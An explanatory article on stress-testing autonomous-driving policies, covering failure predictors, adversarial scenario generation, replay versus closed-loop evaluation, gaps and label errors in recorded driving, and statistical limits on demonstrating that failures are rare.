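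Among the tenth of cases that the predictor rated most likely to fail, 88.5% did fail. That is only 1.5 to 2.1 times the rate expected from random selection, because failures were common. The weakest score in the comparison was right in at most 57.5% of cases at its best setting. Always guessing the more common outcome can't have done better than that, so between 42.5% and 57.5% of all cases must have been failures. The fingerprint contributed little, since the failure rate in the top tenth was 87.4% without it.

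Mei and colleagues also trained the adversary to leave the car a way to avoid a collision. A rule-based expert driver, which knows in advance what every other vehicle will do, tries each scenario. If it avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route, the scenario counts as solvable. This training cut the number of unsolvable scenarios from 606 (4%) to 20 (0.13%), and the remaining scenarios were about as dangerous as before. A real car doesn't know what other vehicles will do, so some of the "solvable" scenarios may still be unfair tests.

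They then trained policies in four ways and compared the crash rates:

| Training method | Crashes in normal traffic | Crashes under attack | Steps until normal crash rate fell below 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% | Not reached |
| Ordinary adversary | 16.0% | 35.8% | 950,002 |
| Adversary with solvable scenarios | 14.8% | 33.3% | 692,842 |
| The same, with the failure predictor | 11.8% | 31.4% | 564,274 |

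The full method needed 40.6% fewer steps than the ordinary adversary. About two thirds of that reduction came from making the scenarios solvable and a third from the predictor. The step count excludes the simulations Mei and colleagues needed to train the predictor and judge which scenarios were solvable. The test set had only 98 scenarios, so the predictor's three-percentage-point reduction in crashes in normal traffic amounts to about three scenarios.

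These results concern training, but a tester could divide the work the same way. A score from recorded driving would rank the situations, and an adversary would start a few seconds before each of the most suspicious ones, much as the backward algorithm starts near a known collision. At the truck's 8.9 hours of training per situation, stress testing 100 situations would take 37 days, while testing the top five would take less than two. Starting from different situations would also limit the harm from mode collapse, since an adversary that finds only one failure in each would still find up to five. The tester should also run the adversary on a few situations chosen at random, because the score may have ranked the most dangerous ones near the bottom.

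## What recorded driving cannot reveal

A filter can only rank situations that resemble recorded ones. If every recording comes from summer, the filter won't select a snowy crossing for testing at any threshold. Recordings also don't show what would have happened if the car had acted differently, and they go out of date when developers change the policy.

### Situations missing from the records

A policy's overall failure probability is the average of its failure rates in each kind of situation, weighted by that situation's share of driving. Filtering a log can help engineers lower the failure rate only for the situations in the log.

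Suppose developers record a million approaches to pedestrian crossings between May and September, all on clear roads. Over the next year, 5% of approaches will be in snow, where the policy drives much worse.

| Condition | Share of recordings | Share of next year's driving | Failure rate | Contribution to overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 100% | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095% |
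| Snow | 0% | 5% | 1 in 200 | 0.025% |

The filter flags 1% of the recordings and catches 90 of the 100 failures, so testers who check the flagged recordings find failures 90 times as often as they would by picking recordings at random. Engineers repair all 90 without causing new ones. The failure rate on the recorded approaches falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over the next year, however, the rate falls only from about 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 3,900, because the repairs leave the risk from snow almost unchanged. Snow accounted for 72% of the total risk before the repairs and accounts for 96% afterwards.

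Testing a random sample of the unflagged recordings wouldn't expose the problem, because none of them shows snow. A monitor for unfamiliar images, such as SelfOracle, might flag a snowy approach, but only once the car has recorded one.

Recorded driving also lacks situations that the policy's own behavior avoids. If the car always slows to 20 km/h well before a crossing, its logs contain no approaches at 50 km/h. A later version that brakes less might often approach at that speed.

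If driving conditions stay the same, testers can roughly estimate how often the policy will meet types of situation missing from its recordings. Alan Turing and I. J. Good showed that the chance of meeting a new type is about the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once. If 2,000 of a million recorded segments are the only examples of their type, about 0.2% of future segments will be of types not yet seen. If the policy failed in 5% of those segments, they would add 1 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate, as much as all the failures on clear roads in the example. The estimate depends on how finely the tester divides situations into types, and it would not have predicted the snow, because the summer recordings don't represent winter driving.

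### Why replay differs from driving

A policy's errors can build up in closed-loop driving. A replay doesn't show this, because the next image comes from the recorded path even after the policy makes an error.

A car travelling at 30 km/h and pointing 2.5 degrees off course drifts about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds. With an error of half a degree, it drifts as far in 13.5 seconds if the policy doesn't correct it. As the car drifts, its view becomes less like the images the policy was trained on, so the policy's next error may be larger.

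Average error on a recording doesn't distinguish a harmless wobble from a steady drift. Suppose one policy alternates between pointing the car one degree too far left and one degree too far right, while another always points it one degree too far left. Both have an average error of one degree, but the second takes the car a metre off its path in about seven seconds.

Replay can hide possible collisions because other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the new policy does. Suppose a pedestrian in the recording waits at the kerb because the car keeps going. If the new policy hesitates, a real pedestrian might step out, but the recorded one keeps waiting. Replay can also create collisions that would not happen in reality, as Waymo's tests with reacting road users showed.

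### Do offline results predict failures on the road?

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared steering errors on recorded images with driving quality in CARLA. It found only a weak relationship, and two models with identical errors could drive very differently. Errors on images from cameras angled 30 degrees to the side predicted driving quality better than errors on forward images, probably because a side view resembles what the car sees after it has turned off course. The best error measures also correlated with driving quality over 60% better than mean squared error did.

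In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Haq and colleagues (2021) compared offline and closed-loop tests scenario by scenario. They tested three steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, on 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and failed in closed-loop simulation if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

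| Network | Failed in closed loop | Passed offline but failed in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 of 90 | 40 |
| Chauffeur | 72 of 90 | 57 |
| Komanda | 76 of 90 | 53 |

In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. Only two of the 270 results showed the reverse, failing offline but passing in closed loop, and both were close to the limits.

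A filter based on the offline result would have flagged 76 of the 270 cases, 74 of which (97%) failed in closed loop. But it would have missed 150 of the 224 failures, or two thirds, so a low offline error is a poor reason to skip a closed-loop test. The experiment can't show how much such a filter would speed up the search for rare failures, because 83% of all cases failed and even a perfect filter could have improved on random testing by only a factor of 1.2.

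Haq and colleagues also tried to learn rules for when the two kinds of test agree, because simulating a scenario took up to 20–30 minutes. Their best rule was right 71% of the time, so they concluded that offline results couldn't reduce the number of simulations. The rules differed between networks. For Autumn, the two kinds of test disagreed in about 95% of scenarios on curved roads. These networks controlled only the steering, and a score that detects danger might do better than steering error. But no score computed on the recorded path can measure errors that arise only after the car leaves it.

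Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km, with more complex traffic than in the 2018 study, and found even weaker correlations. They attribute this to uneventful recordings, the build-up of errors, and the error measure itself. By that measure, a policy that merges left and one that merges right can have the same error when the expert stays in lane, even if only one of them hits the car alongside.

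Even their best measure, which weights errors by an ensemble's uncertainty, has a correlation of 0.80 with driving scores, so it accounts for only 64% (0.80²) of the variation in those scores. It also compares whole policies, so it would not show on which approaches to a crossing a particular policy will fail.

### Similar accuracy and disturbed inputs

In a May 2026 preprint, *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues tested what happens when the input differs slightly from anything in the recordings. They trained three models on driving recorded at intersections in the German city of Ingolstadt. Each model received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and the ten nearest road users, and predicted the car's path for the next 20 steps. Two models, a simple feedforward network and a transformer, learned by copying the recorded paths.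 The third had the same architecture as the feedforward network but added adversarial imitation, the family of methods that ReMAV's reward model also comes from.

Mohan and colleagues ran the models on a test vehicle at three crossings, without letting them control it. On undisturbed inputs, the average error was only about 5 to 7 centimetres for every model. They then used the models' internal gradients to choose harmful changes to the inputs, with no number changing by more than 0.05. One round of changes moved the end of the predicted path 1.9 to 3.0 metres from the recorded one. These are the errors at the end of the path, in metres, after ten rounds:

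| Model | Crossing 1 | Crossing 2 | Crossing 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 5.3 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Transformer | 6.8 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Adversarial imitation | 5.8 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

Mohan and colleagues conclude that models with similar accuracy can differ markedly in robustness. This is true at individual crossings, where the models differ by up to 2.6 metres. But each model was best at one crossing, and their averages are almost equal, so the results don't show that any of them is more robust overall. The stronger finding is that the models' errors grew from a few centimetres on recorded inputs to several metres on disturbed ones, which testing on recorded inputs alone did not reveal.

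The disturbances were smaller for some inputs than for others. A change of 0.05 moves another vehicle by five centimetres, but if the road's curvature is measured per metre, the same change turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Some of the large errors may therefore be sensible responses to a road that seemed to turn sharply. Since the models never controlled the car, the experiment also doesn't show how many of these errors would have led to a crash.

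### Records after an update

Old recordings remain useful after a driving policy is updated because they show real roads and pedestrians that a car can meet. But the actions and outcomes in them come from the old version. If the new version stops two metres closer to a crossing, it reaches states that the old recordings don't contain.

Once engineers repair the failures a filter has found, the filter can stop being useful for finding more, even if the repairs cause no new faults. Suppose a million recorded segments contain 100 failures, and 80 of them are among the 10,000 segments the filter flags. After engineers repair those 80, the remaining 20 are all in segments the filter ranked as safe. Rerunning the flagged tests will find nothing, while random tests will still find a failure about once in 50,000 runs. The flagged tests remain useful for checking that the repairs still work.

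The overall failure rate can also change when the surroundings change, even if the policy stays the same. Zhao and colleagues give new roads and roadworks as examples.

### Missing and wrong failure labels

A claim about reliability also depends on how well the records describe failures. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either allows a planned action or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed, not which kind of failure occurred.

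Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses only the beliefs that an assessor can justify, so the assessor doesn't have to state exactly how likely every failure rate is. It calculates the confidence under every probability distribution consistent with those beliefs and reports the lowest. In their example, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails less than about once in nine billion decisions and wants 95% confidence in a stated upper limit on its failure rate.

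If the monitor never fails, the missing detail makes no difference. But suppose it makes about 900 billion correct decisions, enough to reach 95% confidence, and then fails once. If the log omits the type of failure, roughly 10 billion more correct decisions would appear to restore the lost confidence. If the assessor knows the type, it takes about 10 trillion. A fleet of 1,000 cars running continuously, each making ten decisions per second, would need about 12 days in the first case and 32 years in the second.

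Distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can reduce confidence in a monitor, because a reliable monitor's failures might almost all be of one type. Suppose the assessor can't rule out that a reliable monitor would never raise a false alarm and would only occasionally miss a danger. A single recorded false alarm is then overwhelming evidence that the monitor is unreliable, and no amount of later success restores confidence. The finite figure of 10 trillion decisions applies only if the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure. These are worst cases, and an assessor with more evidence might need far fewer decisions.

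Salako and Muhammad also give a conservative way to use an incomplete log. If the log contains two failures of unknown type, the assessor calculates the confidence for two false alarms, for two misses, and for one of each, and uses the lowest result.

They don't model wrong labels, which can be even more damaging when failures are rare. Suppose a million segments contain 100 failures, and reviewers recognise 80 of them but also mislabel 0.1% of the harmless segments as failures. The log would contain about 1,080 segments labelled as failures, of which only 7% are real. A failure predictor trained on it would mostly learn the reviewers' mistakes, and the apparent failure rate would be about eleven times the true rate.

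Missed failures make a policy look safer than it is. If reviewers recognise only half of all failures, a clean record of 30,000 random runs supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Some labels are also hard to check even in principle, such as whether a monitor was right to make the car brake, because the answer depends on a model of what would have happened if the car had not braked.

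### Finding failures and showing safety

A filtered test set doesn't measure how often a policy fails overall. Suppose a million recorded segments contain 100 failures, and testers find 80 of them in the 10,000 segments flagged by the filter. The failure rate in the flagged segments is 0.8%, which is 80 times the overall rate of 0.01%. If the policy is then repaired and no longer fails in those segments, their failure rate of zero would understate the overall rate unless the repairs also fixed the other 20 failures.

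Importance weighting alone can't correct for this because a hard threshold never selects the unflagged states, so the tester has to sample them separately.

Suppose the filter flags 1% of driving, and the tester runs 3,000 random flagged segments and 3,000 random unflagged ones without a failure. By the 3/n rule, each group's failure rate is below about 0.1%. The limit for all driving is

0.01 × 0.1% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.1%,

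with at least 90% confidence that both limits hold. With only 300 flagged tests, the overall limit would have been 0.109%, so the other 2,700 barely improved it. Getting the limit down to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests of unflagged segments. A filter can therefore make failures much quicker to find while hardly reducing the testing needed to show that they are rare, unless the tester has independent evidence that the unflagged states are safe.

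Zhao and colleagues point out that the remaining risk can be unknown even after tests have covered every category of situation on a list, because coverage doesn't measure how often each category occurs or how often the policy fails in it. Testing every category equally can also be worse than random testing at finding faults. With 100 categories, each gets 1% of the tests. If the only fault lies in a category that makes up 20% of driving, random testing tries that category 20 times as often.

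Simulation adds an error that more tests can't remove. In an invented example, Zhao and colleagues estimate from 50,000 simulated scenarios that 2.7% to 3.0% end in a near miss. The simulated rate may differ from the real one by up to two percentage points, so the range for real driving widens to 0.7% to 5.0%.

### Adding what the records lack

The most direct way to address these problems is to choose some tests at random. If a fifth of all tests are drawn at random from ordinary driving, every situation the car meets could be selected, and no failure has a weight above five in the estimate. The random samples must represent the driving the policy will do next. In the snow example, samples from the summer recordings would leave the largest risk untested, so the tester would need winter recordings or a simulator that can produce snow.

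Testers can also generate variants of recorded scenes. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, insert a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle that starts out hidden behind something in the scene. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a point where the hidden road user would hit a reference car that follows the recorded route.
2. Choose when the collision would happen and how long before it the road user becomes visible.
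3. Work backwards to find a hidden starting position that fits both times.
4. Use a learned motion model to generate the path between these points, and reject paths that miss the requested warning time by more than 0.2 seconds.
5. Search a library of 1,316 manoeuvres for one that would avoid the collision.

Replaying 33,648 recorded scenes produced only three suitable conflicts with hidden vehicles, while OnCue generated 13,572 valid tests from those scenes. With OnCue, Ma and colleagues could also vary the warning time within the same scene. Increasing it from one second to three reduced how often a planner called PDM-Closed hit a cyclist from 59.1% of cases to 5.5%.

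Another planner, LatentDriver, collided more often when the warning was longer. In 29 cyclist situations, it collided when given three seconds of warning but not when given one, probably because in the one-second version it had passed before the cyclist arrived. A recording with only one timing could therefore make LatentDriver seem to have reacted well when it had only passed first.

Other traffic in these tests follows the recording, so it can't yield to the inserted road user. In 124 of the 644 closed-loop tests, the inserted road user overlapped with someone in the recorded traffic. Leaving these tests out didn't change the main trends for pedestrians and cyclists. The variants also keep the recorded roads, so they cover situations close to the recorded ones but would not reveal a fault on a kind of road that nobody had recorded. They also don't show how often the encounters they test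 happen in real traffic. An adversary can search further from the recordings, but its failures are also hard to weight by how often they would occur.

After an update, testers can often re-score the old recordings without driving, by running the new version on the stored images and giving priority to states where its actions differ from the old version's. This finds changes in behaviour that the old scores would miss, but only in states the old version reached. Testers still need new closed-loop drives to record where the updated policy goes, and a new random sample to check whether the new scores still rank failures above ordinary driving.
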